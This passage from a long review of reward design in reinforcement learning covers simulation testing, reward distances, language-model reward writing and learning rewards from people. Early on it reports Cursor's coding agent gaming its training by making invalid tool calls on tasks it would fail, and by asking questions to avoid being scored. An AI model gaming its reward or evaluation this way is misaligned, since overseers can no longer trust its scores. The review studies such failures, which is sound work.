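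This evidence is more specific than the evidence in the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI could check directly what the reward favoured. It still falls short of an experiment, because OpenAI does not report training the same model with and without that reward. Answers with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to encourage.

The other account comes from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on the responses of real users, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer could therefore keep a failed task from lowering its reward by making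 an invalid call, and it learned to do this on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing, and the share of responses with edits fell. Cursor noticed and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate. In both cases the agent had found a way to avoid being scored, like the simulated cars that did better by staying parked. Cursor had access to the reward and the training data, so its diagnosis is plausible. It published a chart of Composer's editing rate over time, but no figures for the broken tool calls.

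Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking harder to get away with, because people trying to finish their work will notice it. This is convincing for code that doesn't run, but less so for flattery, which the users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like.

### Which cases become public

Nobody can estimate from these cases how common such failures are, because they became public for unusual reasons. A former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked Facebook's documents. Obermeyer and colleagues had the kind of data on a commercial algorithm that outside researchers rarely get. Mentions of goblins are easy to notice and count, and Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* reports that users found the instruction against them in Codex before OpenAI explained it. A slight drop in a model's thoroughness would be much harder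 to spot. Developers also have little reason to publish faults that they catch before release, or to describe the rewards that worked. In the year to May 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, and outsiders can't tell how many of them had faults that nobody noticed.

It is equally hard to know what would have happened under a different objective. A Facebook feed that ignored reactions from the start might have spread less misinformation, or publishers might have learned to exploit comments instead. Only the health-care study retrained models on alternative targets, but nobody observed what happened to patients chosen by the new models. Companies with many users can run controlled comparisons. Facebook once switched off some safety measures for a subset of users, who then saw more misinformation and low-quality posts, according to Merrill and Oremus. A similar trial that changed only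 the weight on angry reactions would have shown how much of the harm came from that weight.

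## Trials of simulation testing and expert input

OpenAI and Cursor dealt with the faults described above after people had begun using the products. To catch such faults earlier, designers usually train an agent in simulation, inspect its behaviour, revise the reward and train again. A simulated van with the time-only reward would reach 150 km/h on its first open road, and anyone watching its speed would see that the reward was missing something. In heavy traffic the same van would look fine, so whether the designer notices the fault depends on which situations they test.

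### Searching for situations where the reward fails

Random testing is slow when failures are rare. If a car misbehaves in one situation in 100,000, the designer needs to test about 300,000 random situations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it do so at least once. Researchers have therefore written programs that search for failures. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) cites several from 2018, including some that use optimisation to generate dangerous traffic and one that learns to predict where an agent will fail. All of them need a definition of failure, such as a collision. A designer who never thought of passenger comfort would leave it out of both the reward and the definition, so the search would not report a car that makes its passengers sick.

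He and Dragan's own method does without such a definition. It looks for situations in which the designer's reward so far leaves the right behaviour unclear. The program treats the reward as evidence about the true reward, an idea from inverse reward design, and assumes only that it works fairly well in the situations the designer has already tested:

probability of writing weights w, if the true weights are w\* ∝ exp(β × true reward of the driving that w produces in those situations)

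A larger β describes a designer who makes fewer mistakes.

Many weights can fit the same tests. On an empty road, a large penalty for driving close to other cars produces the same trip as a small one, so a reward written for that road gives no evidence of how large the penalty should be. The program keeps a sample of plausible weights and plans the best drive for each in a random set of new situations. It then shows the designer the situation where a revised reward should narrow down the weights most.

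He and Dragan tried this on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane past other cars and traffic cones. The reward had six terms, covering speed, control effort, lane position, closeness to cars, closeness to obstacles and leaving the road. In the first trial, a program with a known true reward took the designer's place. The method led to better driving in unseen situations than choosing situations at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Crowded situations tended to repeat problems that earlier revisions had solved. In one situation the method found, the current reward led to a crash on a fairly empty road with two other cars.

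In the second trial, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution designed rewards over four rounds with each method. Nobody had a true reward for the experts' preferences, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as no collisions, no driving off the road and no stopping. Rewards designed with their method led to the fewest violations. In some of the situations that the experts rated worst, the car broke none of the seven rules but, for example, narrowly missed another car, so a search for broken rules would not have found these situations.

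The trials provide less evidence about omitted objectives. The program picks situations based on its uncertainty about the six weights it already has. If the reward has no term for damage to the cargo, the program won't choose a road full of potholes to test for it, and the designer will see the damage only if such a road comes up for another reason. The designer can add a term partway through, but only after a person notices that it is missing. The program then recalculates its estimates from all the earlier rewards.

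The method also has to plan a drive for every sampled set of weights in every candidate situation. That was feasible for a toy car with known physics. He and Dragan say that training a reinforcement learning agent each time would be intractable, and they leave a more efficient way to combine their method with reinforcement learning as an open problem.

### Comparing two rewards without training an agent

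Training is expensive, and a bad result may come from the learning method instead of the reward, so some researchers compare reward functions directly. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why measuring the numerical distance between them does not work. Multiplying a reward by a thousand changes its values but not how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

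*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduces a distance called EPIC that avoids both problems. The calculation first removes any potential-based shaping. It then takes a sample of steps, finds the correlation ρ between the two rewards over that sample, and converts it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Suppose that the true reward penalises time and energy equally and that, without the shaping, the two penalties vary independently and by the same amount across the sample.

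| Reward compared with the true one | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Both penalties ten times larger | 1 | 0 |
| Energy at half its weight | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Energy left out | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Both signs reversed | −1 | 1 |

By this measure, leaving energy out is a little over twice as bad as halving its weight, but in the van example it did about 25 times as much harm. The measure is a correlation over sampled steps, so it does not show how extreme an agent's behavior will become.

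The EPIC paper proves that a small distance between two reward functions limits how much an agent can lose by following the best policy for the wrong one. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues consider that guarantee too weak, and show that EPIC sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the worst-case loss as they define it. Their own family of distances sets both, but unlike EPIC, these distances can't be calculated without knowing how the environment responds to each action.

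These distances also require the true reward, so they are mainly useful to researchers testing methods on tasks where they wrote the true reward themselves. The alignment score described earlier requires only a person's ranking of sample runs. In the food-and-water grid, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores from 12 runs closely matched scores from 1,200. They advise choosing runs that differ widely, since a fault may not show up in a set of similar runs. If every run does equally well on the omitted objective, the score cannot reveal the omission.

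### What simulated tests miss

Simulators also leave things out. The other cars in He and Dragan's simulator drove at constant speed, so the merging car could never make another driver brake. He and Dragan warn that their method works best when the test situations include everything the car will meet on the road. If neither the reward nor the simulator includes tyre wear, running more simulated trips will not reveal the omission.

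People can also miss a fault that the simulator does reproduce. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of trained agents and rated how fully each had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation with the benchmark's score of 0.78 on simple robot-arm tasks, 0.36 on tasks that involved caring for a patient, and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. The low correlations were partly due to the benchmarks, since the humanoid one gave high scores to hopping backwards. But a viewer also can't see how hard a robot presses on someone's arm, so the researchers recommend giving judges such measurements along with the video. An AI model they used to judge videos also scored some in which the camera angle hid the result.

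Repeated testing risks overfitting, which Booth and colleagues found in 68 per cent of the rewards they could check for it. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping some situations for a final test and by training with a second algorithm. Faults that only a more capable agent would exploit are harder to guard against, such as the one in Pan and colleagues' traffic task that rewarded parking on the slip road.

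### From stated aims to measurable attributes

Designers can ask people at the start what they care about, instead of waiting for a test to expose a missing objective. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a three-step procedure for this, intended for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning.

The designer begins by listing every aim that people mention and asking why each one matters, until no more basic reason remains. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both about time, while "avoid tolls" and "take fuel-efficient routes" are about cost. "Drive safely" becomes fewer collisions, and "drive smoothly" becomes less discomfort for passengers. This should remove many of the heuristics that auditors found in driving rewards, such as staying in the middle of the lane.

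The next step is to find attributes that measure these fundamental objectives. Trip duration and dollars are easy choices for time and cost. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk (how quickly acceleration changes), but a heavy van could hit a pedestrian without slowing much. Discomfort is also hard to measure. Abouelazm and colleagues found no standard definition of safety, progress or comfort that a driving reward could use. The main industry standard for comfort covers vibrations that affect the passenger's spine, and depends on the passenger's age and height.

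The resulting list usually contains more attributes than the designer wants to measure, and some of them overlap. Shi and Knox deal with this by drawing a causal graph, with an arrow from each attribute to the ones it affects. An attribute counts as covered if the reward includes it or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose hard braking is the only cause of brake wear and discomfort in the graph. If braking costs 1 to measure, brake wear 3 and discomfort 5, the designer can cover all three at a cost of 1 by measuring only braking. If rough roads also cause discomfort, the designer must also measure either the road surface or discomfort itself. Shi and Knox prove that a standard network-flow algorithm efficiently finds the lowest-cost set of attributes that covers the whole list.

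A reward can cover an attribute in this sense without treating it properly. In the delivery van example, speed determines both trip time and energy, so speed alone would cover them. But Shi and Knox's reward is a weighted sum, and a fixed weight on speed makes the van go as fast or as slowly as it can, never at 58 km/h. They follow earlier work in putting any curvature into the terms themselves, so the designer would need one term for 1/v and another for v², which are time and energy again. Rewarding the causes of outcomes also risks the unsafe shaping that the driving audits found. For example, a penalty for hard braking may protect passengers' comfort, but it also discourages an emergency stop.

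### How each answer narrows the weights

The last step is to set the weights by asking somebody which of two imagined outcomes is better. Suppose only time and fuel matter. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight on each ten minutes saved, and 1 − w the weight on each litre saved. If the person would rather save ten minutes than one litre, then w must be larger than 1 − w, so w must be greater than one half.

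| Choice | Answer | Possible values of w afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Save 10 minutes or 1 litre | 10 minutes | 0.5 to 1 |
| Save 10 minutes or 3 litres | 3 litres | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Save 30 minutes or 5 litres | 30 minutes | 0.625 to 0.75 |

After three answers, ten minutes must be worth between 1.7 and 3 litres. Each question halves the remaining range, so ten answers would leave less than a thousandth of the original. With more attributes, the possible weights form a region with many sides, and each answer removes the part on one side of a plane. Shi and Knox use existing methods that place each plane near the centre of the remaining region, so the number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes.

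The outcomes do not have to come from real trips, so the designer can pose the most useful comparison and round the figures to make it easier to read. Answers never contradict each other, because the procedure asks only about weights that are still possible, so a mistake goes undetected. If the person's true w is 0.4 and they answer the first question wrongly, the procedure permanently discards 0.4, and later answers push the estimate towards 0.5.

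Shi and Knox offer proofs and worked examples but no trial with users, so nobody knows whether people can list their aims and answer these questions reliably. The procedure also depends entirely on its first step, listing the aims. If nobody mentions damage to the parcels, the reward has no term for it. The questions then compare trips only on other grounds, so no answer can give damage any weight. Asking "why" makes the stated aims more basic but doesn't check whether the list is complete.

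Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a similar idea with language models in place of people. One model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator, and together they choose a few measurable attributes. A language model then reads a description of the objectives and chooses between imagined outcomes, and the system fits weights to those choices. The outcomes differ in at most two attributes to make them easier to compare.

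The researchers gave the system the kind of description that a careful person might write. In the insulin task with health as the main objective, the system's reward had an alignment score of 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a model wrote the whole reward directly from the same description. On one of the traffic rewards, the system scored near zero and the direct method scored 0.27. These scores are averages over only three repetitions, and some vary widely. The insulin result suggests that models, like people, may be better at judging a trade-off between two outcomes than at writing a formula for it.

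In a separate test, the true reward function generated the answers, and the system used 1,000 error-free answers or 2,000 noisy ones, more than most people would be willing to give. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also leave open whether people could reason sensibly about imagined outcomes that may be physically impossible.

### Language models that write and revise rewards

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for the cycle, described earlier, in which a language model writes and revises reward code. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions in each round. For each revision, it received the best reward from the previous round and a summary of how the value of each term in that reward had changed during training. Each search ran for five rounds, and the researchers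 ran five searches per task, so they trained about 400 agents for each task.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks. This figure seems to include ties, because in their detailed results they describe Eureka as equalling or exceeding the experts on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of 20 in the other. Removing the summaries of individual reward terms lowered the average score on the nine-task set by 28.6 per cent.

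Eureka picks the best reward by a score that comes with the task, such as whether a hand has passed an object to the other hand, so its search does not account for any objective missing from that score. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, and they tried replacing the score with a person's written comments while teaching a simulated humanoid to run. The comments supplied an objective that the score had left out, and the resulting gait was slower but looked safer and more stable. Most of 20 people who compared videos preferred it to the gait of the agent trained on the best automatic reward.

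*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices for systems that design rewards iteratively and found that only four clearly helped, most of them simple, such as summarising the feedback. The researchers combined a few simple choices into two systems that ranked above the six earlier ones they tested. But none of the eight consistently produced agents that both succeeded and moved naturally on the patient-care and humanoid tasks. The researchers expect the gap between success and natural movement to widen as the methods improve, unless natural movement becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

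*When LLM Reward Design Fails* treats a bad reward as a bug to diagnose. The researchers found two common faults in rewards written by a language model: bonuses that accumulate whether or not the agent finishes, and misinterpretations of the simulator's data. After a short training run, their system warns the model if, for example, the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20 per cent of the time. In a task where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, success rose from 2.3 per cent with no shaping to 97.6 per cent with a reward the model had revised in this way.

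Further tests cast doubt on whether the diagnosis caused such gains. Giving the model only a fixed list of common faults produced much of the improvement. When the researchers gave the same guidance to models that wrote the reward only once, revision showed no reliable benefit in any of six comparisons after correction for multiple tests. The warning also relies on a separate measure of success. In running and hopping tasks, which have no clear point of success, the warning raised false alarms and made the revisions worse.

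### Whether feedback tools help designers

Few studies measure whether a tool helps people design better rewards. The two studies of the alignment score found large gains and also recorded how hard participants found the work. When participants chose between two rewards in the food-and-water grid, their average rating for mental workload fell from 3.2 without the score to 2.0 with it, on a seven-point scale. They also took about half as long with the score, although that difference was not statistically significant. Three of the 11 participants chose correctly every time without any help.

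In the lunar lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, the comparison group could already check whether each pair of runs agreed with the expert, so the alignment score only combined those checks into one number. Even so, the group with the score reported about 30 per cent less workload and produced better rewards. If the result holds in larger groups, some errors in setting weights may come from having to keep track of many comparisons at once, which software can do easily.

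The tool shifts part of the work to an expert. In the lander study, one of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips. The earlier study took its ranking from the task's true measure of success, so its time savings don't include the work an expert would have to do in a real project.

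## Trials of learning rewards from people

With the tools in the last section, a person writes the reward or helps set its weights. In reward learning, a program infers the reward from what people do or choose. In one branch, inverse reinforcement learning, the program uses demonstrations to search for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores best.

Suppose an experienced driver takes the delivery van along its 100 km route at 58 km/h, and a program has to infer from that speed how much the driver cares about time relative to energy. With a weight of a on each hour and b on v², the cost 100a/v + bv² is lowest when a/b = v³/50. At 58 km/h, v³ is about 200,000, so the ratio is about 4,000, the same as in the original formula (20 and 0.005). The program cannot recover the scale of the weights, since 40 and 0.01 lead to the same speed. Weights of zero also fit, because every speed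 is then equally good.

### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to perform as well as an expert without knowing the expert's weights. If the true reward is a weighted sum, a policy's average return depends only on its average total for each attribute. A policy with the same averages as the expert therefore earns the same return, whatever the true weights are. Their method works as follows:

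1. Average the attribute totals over the expert's demonstrations.
2. Pick any policy and measure its totals.
3. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin.
4. Train the best policy for those weights and measure its totals.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the margin is negligible.

Some mixture of the resulting policies then does almost as well as the expert, but it may look nothing like the demonstrations. Suppose the expert always follows the compromise policy from earlier, which scores 4 for speed and 4 for comfort. The van could get the same average scores by using the frightening policy (10, 0) on 40 per cent of trips, the very slow one (0, 10) on another 40 per cent, and a slow, rough one (0, 0) on the rest.

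Abbeel and Ng tried the method on a simulated motorway where the driver's car moved faster than all the others. The reward had 15 attributes, covering the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous.

| Style | Time in collision, demonstration | Time in collision, learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
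|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The signs of the weights make sense, and the weight on collisions was close to zero for the driver who ignored other cars. But Abbeel and Ng had no true reward to compare the weights with, and they picked each final policy by inspecting the candidates.

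They also had to choose the 15 attributes. If the expert cares about something outside those 15, the analysis shows that the shortfall is at most proportional to the size of the missing part of the reward. This limit is reassuring if the missing part is a slight preference, but of little use if it is an objective as important as avoiding pedestrians.

### Choosing between explanations

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the ambiguity by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose well. In their model, when the outcome of each action is certain,

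probability of a route = exp(reward of the route) / sum of exp(reward) over all routes

This distribution has the maximum entropy of all those that match the expert's average totals, so it favours particular routes no more than is needed to match them.

Suppose a driver chooses between a main road and a back road. On one journey the main road saves ten minutes but uses an extra litre of fuel, and the driver takes it three times in four. Odds of 3 to 1 mean the main road's reward is higher by ln 3, about 1.1. On another journey it saves ten minutes but uses two extra litres, and the driver takes it half the time, so the two rewards are equal. Ten minutes must therefore be worth 2.2 and a litre 1.1. Weights of zero no longer fit, because they would predict an even split on both journeys.

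An earlier type of model applied a similar formula to each turning instead of each whole route, and Ziebart and colleagues show why this can mislead. Suppose three routes are equally good, but two of them share their first road. The older model gives those two a probability of 25 per cent each and the third 50 per cent, and these probabilities can change when the journey is reversed. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third in both directions.

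"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested a model of route choice on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The model's routes matched 78.8 per cent of the drivers' actual routes by distance, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that always chose the fastest route. The drivers presumably cared about time, safety, stress and fuel, but the model's 22 attributes described only roads and turns. The penalty it learned for a hard left turn may therefore combine danger, delay and annoyance. That penalty helps predict a taxi driver's route, but a designer could not use it to make a vehicle safer but slower.

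### Comparisons and recorded movement

Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate but easy to recognise. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people which of two short clips of an agent's behaviour they preferred. The standard model of such choices has the same form as the route formula:

probability of preferring clip A to clip B = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

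where R is the total learned reward over a clip. A program adjusts a neural network until these probabilities fit people's answers, and the agent trains on the network's scores. Reward models for language models work in much the same way. The queries described in the last section fit weights to a list of attributes, whereas here nobody has to write the list.

The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots, with feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach behaviours such as a backflip and driving with the flow of traffic. Christiano and colleagues point out that it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for these behaviours by hand. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the backflip took 900 choices, each between two clips. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018)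 combined such comparisons with demonstrations.

Moving naturally is another objective that is hard to put into a formula, but it can be learned from recordings of movement. Peng and colleagues did this for simulated characters in *AMP* (2021). A second network learns to tell the character's movements from recorded ones, and the character earns a style reward when the network classifies its movements as recorded. The full reward is still a weighted sum of the task reward and the style reward, according to the documentation of Rofunc, a robotics software package.

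*Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* applied the idea to a real four-legged robot. A style reward learned from a few seconds of German Shepherd motion capture produced energy-efficient movement with natural changes of gait. Other designers have sought such movement with a dozen or more hand-written reward terms. The dog presumably moves efficiently, so copying it saves energy. But the style reward depends only on the robot's state before and after each time step. Motor strain affects the score only if it changes how the robot moves, so a designer worried about burnt-out motors would still need a term for strain.

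### Preferences inferred from an unbroken vase

People rarely mention objectives that their surroundings already satisfy. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argue that the surroundings are evidence of these unstated objectives. If someone has been walking around a room for a while and a fragile vase is still standing in it, that person probably cares about the vase.

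Suppose somebody who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on half of all crossings, and somebody who did care never would. An intact vase then doubles the odds that the person cares after one crossing, and multiplies them by 1,024 after ten. Shah and colleagues' method does this calculation for every attribute at once. It accounts for all the ways the person could have acted before the robot arrived, and finds the weights that make the present state of the room most likely. It then adds the inferred reward to the one the designer wrote.

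They tried it in small grid worlds, against the designer's reward alone and against a penalty for any change to the room's measured attributes.

| Task | Designer's reward alone | Penalty for any change | Inferred preferences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| The same, with a moving toy train | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Pick apples, with no stated reward | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
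| Keep the train supplied with batteries, unasked | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Avoid a vase that the person never went near | Failed | Succeeded | Failed |

With the penalty for change, the robot immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. The inferred reward put no weight on the train's position, since the person had evidently let the train run.

In the last task, the method could not infer whether the person cared about the vase, because the person's route never went near it and it would have survived either way. When Shah and colleagues changed the program to allow for the person having started anywhere, its calculation included routes that would have broken the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

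The program must also assume how long the person has been there. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid, but it underestimates how much the person wanted what they were working towards. For example, if it assumes that the person took 100 steps to put two apples in a basket, it infers that the person hardly wants apples.

Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic. The program knew exactly how the world worked and was given hand-written attributes, including the number of broken vases. A designer who thought to include that attribute might also have thought to penalise broken vases. Shah and colleagues add that some conditions people value, such as oxygen in the atmosphere, aren't the result of human effort, so the method would not infer a preference for them.

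*Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) sets a more varied test for simulated household robots, with 290 preferences such as filling a cup only halfway or cleaning a surface before putting things on it. A robot sees three unlabeled past episodes and then gets an incomplete instruction in a new scene.

### Objectives missing from a learned reward

A program that learns weights for a fixed list of attributes can leave out an objective just as a designer can, and it may attribute that objective's effects to an attribute on the list. Suppose the van's driver slows to 50 km/h because the parcels are fragile. With only time and energy on its list, the program finds a/b = 2,500. If an hour is valued at 20 dollars, the weight on energy is then 0.008 instead of 0.005. These weights fit the driver's speed perfectly, but the van will drive too slowly when the parcels are sturdy, and nothing in the learned reward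 would make it slow down further on a rough road.

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to detect and repair some of these omissions. In its main example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop and a person pushes the arm away. The program estimates how well its known attributes explain the push. If they explain it well, the program adjusts their weights. If not, it prompts the person to teach it a new attribute.

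To teach the attribute, the person moves the arm from a position where the attribute is high, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is low. Each position along the way should score lower than the one before, so a single movement supplies many comparisons. A typical movement had 39 recorded positions, which give 741 ordered pairs, and ten movements give more than 7,000. A neural network learns the attribute from these pairs, and the program then uses the original push to set the attribute's weight.

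Bobu and colleagues compared their method with maximum-entropy learning from full demonstrations in three tasks, each with one attribute missing. Their method learned a reward closer to the true one at every amount of data, although the demonstrations contained more recorded positions. Twelve people then taught attributes in a simulator. Their attributes were less accurate than an expert's, but the resulting rewards were still better than those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the physical robot.

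The participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which attribute to teach. In a home, the person would have to work out what was missing, and Bobu and colleagues doubt that people would know how to teach something as abstract as comfort. Somebody also has to notice the problem and push the robot, and the robot detects a missing attribute only if the attributes it knows explain the push badly. It would detect nothing missing in the case of the driver with the fragile parcels, because the wrong energy weight explains the speed of 50 km/h perfectly. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that people can teach attributes one by one before the robot starts work, which again requires someone to list them.

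### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

A neural network can learn the whole reward without the fixed list, but it can mistake something that merely accompanies good behavior for its cause. Tien, He and colleagues tested this with simulated robot arms in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They wrote a true reward for each task, used it to answer 52,326 comparisons, and trained a network on the answers. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true one.

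| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing agents above the successful ones, so the fault was in the rewards, not the agents' training. In the feeding task, nearly all the examples showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. Ranking these examples by shorter distance to the mouth gives the same order as ranking them by lower position on the front-to-back axis. The network learned to reward the lower position, so the robot got more reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The van's linear energy measure failed in the same way at untested speeds.

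High accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of good behaviour. One set of networks with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than networks with 98.5 per cent accuracy that had trained on less data. In the reaching task, removing irrelevant measurements such as joint speeds helped a great deal. In the itch task, more data and larger networks did not help, but adding a ready-made signal that the robot had scratched the itch did. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for straying from the situations in the training examples, but performance got even worse.

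Another of their experiments comes closest to leaving out an objective. When the network that learned the reward from people's choices had all the information relevant to the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. When the network had no information about the food, success fell to 4 per cent, because the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. An agent with the same restricted information succeeded 99 per cent of the time when it trained on the true reward. The robot could therefore do the task without information about the food, and it failed because the network could not learn from people's choices that the food mattered.

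These results compare learned and hand-written rewards on tasks that already had a good hand-written reward, where learning has the least to offer. The comparisons used to learn the rewards were also all made before training. New comparisons, made as the agent changes, would let a person reject the spoon behind the head as soon as it appeared. Tien and colleagues expect this to help with some of the failures, but consider hidden causes an open problem.

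### Why behaviour alone does not fix preferences

All these methods assume something about how people turn preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and some planner would produce that behaviour from any reward function.

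Take the driver who travels at 58 km/h. Perhaps the driver weighs time against energy and plans fairly well. The following explanations fit equally well:

- The driver plans perfectly and wants only to do exactly what he or she does at each moment.
- The driver wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The driver wants to waste as much time and energy as possible, and always chooses the worst way of doing so.

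More observation cannot separate these explanations, since each predicts the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't work here either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The first two explanations are close to the shortest possible, because they add little to a description of the behaviour. The third is about as long as the sensible explanation, since it only reverses the signs of the reward and the planner.

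They conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the first two, and support this by pointing to the detail in human biases. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, because one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

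This doesn't affect Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which holds whatever the true weights are. It becomes a problem when the designer wants the agent to do better than the person, because the agent then has to identify which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves see "no reason for despair". People routinely judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that a program could use too. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) had already tried this by writing particular human errors into the model. In one experiment, 50 participants watched an imaginary person who went to a doughnut shop more often than to a vegetarian café. The participants considered how that person planned, and didn't simply assume the person preferred the place they visited more often. A program with a similar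 model of temptation can draw the same inference, but its designer has to decide what counts as temptation.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) accepts the theorem and discusses the alternative of asking people what they want. People may not answer honestly, and the wording of a question can change the answer, so a program that relies on what people say also needs assumptions about their answers.

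### Means mistaken for ends

People's choices also reflect what they expect to happen next. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but eat them to stay healthy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that mistaking a means for an end can produce the worst possible behaviour.

The delivery van can illustrate the three situations in their example. An idle van has a 1 per cent chance of receiving an order at each step, and gets no reward while it waits. Driving with a parcel gives a reward of −1 per step. Delivering the parcel gives a reward of 100, after which the van is idle again. A van that delivers each parcel promptly averages a reward of about 0.97 per step.

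Now suppose people compare single steps and judge each by what it will lead to. A van on the road with a parcel is about to deliver it, so they value this at 97 more than being idle, and delivery at 99 more. Marklund and colleagues prove that the usual comparison method, which assumes that people judge only the reward within each clip, will learn these values as the reward. The learned reward for carrying a parcel is then almost as high as for delivering it. Since a delivery means about 100 idle steps, the best policy under the learned reward is to drive around with the same parcel forever. This policy's true average reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

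A much smaller error would also make the van keep the parcel. If the rest of the learned reward is right, this happens whenever the reward for being on the road is above about 1, a hundredth of the reward for delivery. The effect depends on two features of the example: the van can rarely repeat a delivery, and it can easily prolong the drive before one.

The proof covers only this example, but Marklund and colleagues find the same pattern in the Atari experiments that combined comparisons with demonstrations. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. It had learned a reward function that rewarded being at the top of the ladder, so it stayed there indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder that learns from transcripts of good sessions. Patients in this therapy practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer.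 The AI gets no more reward once a cured patient leaves, so it might keep setting one-minute exercises forever.

They concede that the designer of such a therapist would notice and fix that fault, but another intermediate step could cause the same problem. One proposed solution is to interpret people's choices as judgements of how much worse each action is than the best available one. Driving past the customer's door then counts as a mistake each time, and the best policy stays the best. But Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Knox and others in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated this difference.

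## Trials of agents that allow for an incomplete reward

Written and learned rewards can both leave something out, and testing may not reveal the omission. Some researchers therefore try to build agents that behave acceptably even when their reward is incomplete. Such an agent may treat the reward as evidence of what its designer wants, avoid disturbing its surroundings, or stop short of the highest possible score.

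### Treating the written reward as evidence

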